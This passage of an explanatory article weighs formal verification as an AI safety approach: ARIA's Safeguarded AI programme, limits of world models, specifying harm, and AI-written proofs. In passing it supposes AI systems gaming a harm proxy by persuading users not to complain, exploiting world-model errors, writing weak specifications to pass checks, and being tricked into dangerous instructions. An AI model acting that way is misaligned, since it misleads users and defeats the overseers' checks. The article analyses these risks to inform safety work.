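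ARIA lists 22 teams working on the underlying theory. Eight new cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also has a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

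### Is the world too complex to model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He adds that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which is very hard to get. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic objects similarly to proposals that need a formal model of biology. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says they would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

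Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

The formula is correct, but a useful guarantee over many steps requires a very small ε. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, and keeping it at 90% requires an ε of about 0.0001. Nobody has a good way to establish such a small ε for a complicated environment. Even the improved camera substitute of 2026 had no proven limit on its error. Measuring ε on ordinary cases isn't enough, because a capable planner may seek out the situations where the model is wrong, much as an attack finds the rare input that fools a classifier.

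For human behaviour, they suggest proving safety for every action in a set of possible actions. This removes the need to predict what people will do, but the safety requirement may then not hold. For the networks that advise pilots, it did not hold if the pilot always chose the worst acceleration allowed.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a plan has to work along only one path and an agent can correct its mistakes on the way, whereas a proof has to cover every path in advance. The AI's own model may also be unreadable. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and readability may conflict when a model includes people.

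Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't show that the models will be accurate enough for the promised guarantee.

### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that it is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the AI believes is harmful would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases.

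A measurable substitute for harm may stop reflecting actual harm once a system optimises for it. For example, if harm is measured by the number of complaints, a chatbot can lower that number by persuading unhappy users not to complain.

One response is to start with bounded domains, where the rules are easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. This works for the synthesiser if the goal is to prove that it compares every order with a list of forbidden sequences, which requires no biology. Proving that it never makes anything dangerous would require the knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

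Results from 2025 and 2026 support this response for small controllers, such as those in the closed-loop competition, but there is much less evidence for larger physical systems. One ARIA team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. This is useful groundwork for a verified system, but not yet one in operation. ARIA gave up the most obvious chance to produce one within the programme when it dropped the second round. It cited the speed of AI progress, so the decision doesn't show that the approach had failed.

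Even a successful system in a bounded domain would not restrain a general-purpose model that someone else releases. The original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA now says this assumption turned out to be false. Focusing on bounded domains is therefore a good approach to making a power grid safe, but it does not provide guarantees about AI in general.

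### Can AI write the missing proofs?

Critics can also point out that the proofs so far cover very small cases. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that learned to add numbers. An automatic method turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and the verifier Dafny proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those missing from the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The compact proofs described earlier also concern tiny networks.

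Proofs about conventional software are possible for more than toy examples, but they take a lot of labour. According to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 27 person-years. Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks in a US defence research agency (DARPA) project that included a manned helicopter. She expects AI to reduce the labour.

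This reply has the most recent evidence behind it. As the previous section described, AI systems have proved hard theorems in Lean but are much less successful with verified programs. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This holds for the proof, but an AI can still write a specification too weak to mean much. Ammann accepts that as proofs get larger, trust depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

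A proof also omits whatever its model of the machine omits. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They want to extend the proofs to the chips and sensors. This would bring back the problem of modelling the physical world, but for parts that engineers design and can keep simple.

Better provers will help less with language models themselves. If somebody can trick a model into giving dangerous instructions, the claim that it never gives them is false, and no prover can prove it. Even when a claim about a model is true, the only proof may be a case-by-case check far too long for any computer to finish.

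AI-written proofs are therefore mainly useful for making software safer in a world that also contains unverified AI. Hatfield-Dodds supports that use, but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI systems and thinks verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. ARIA's new plan is close to the use he supports, but it still depends on the AI agents that write the software and proofs. Ammann lists it as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
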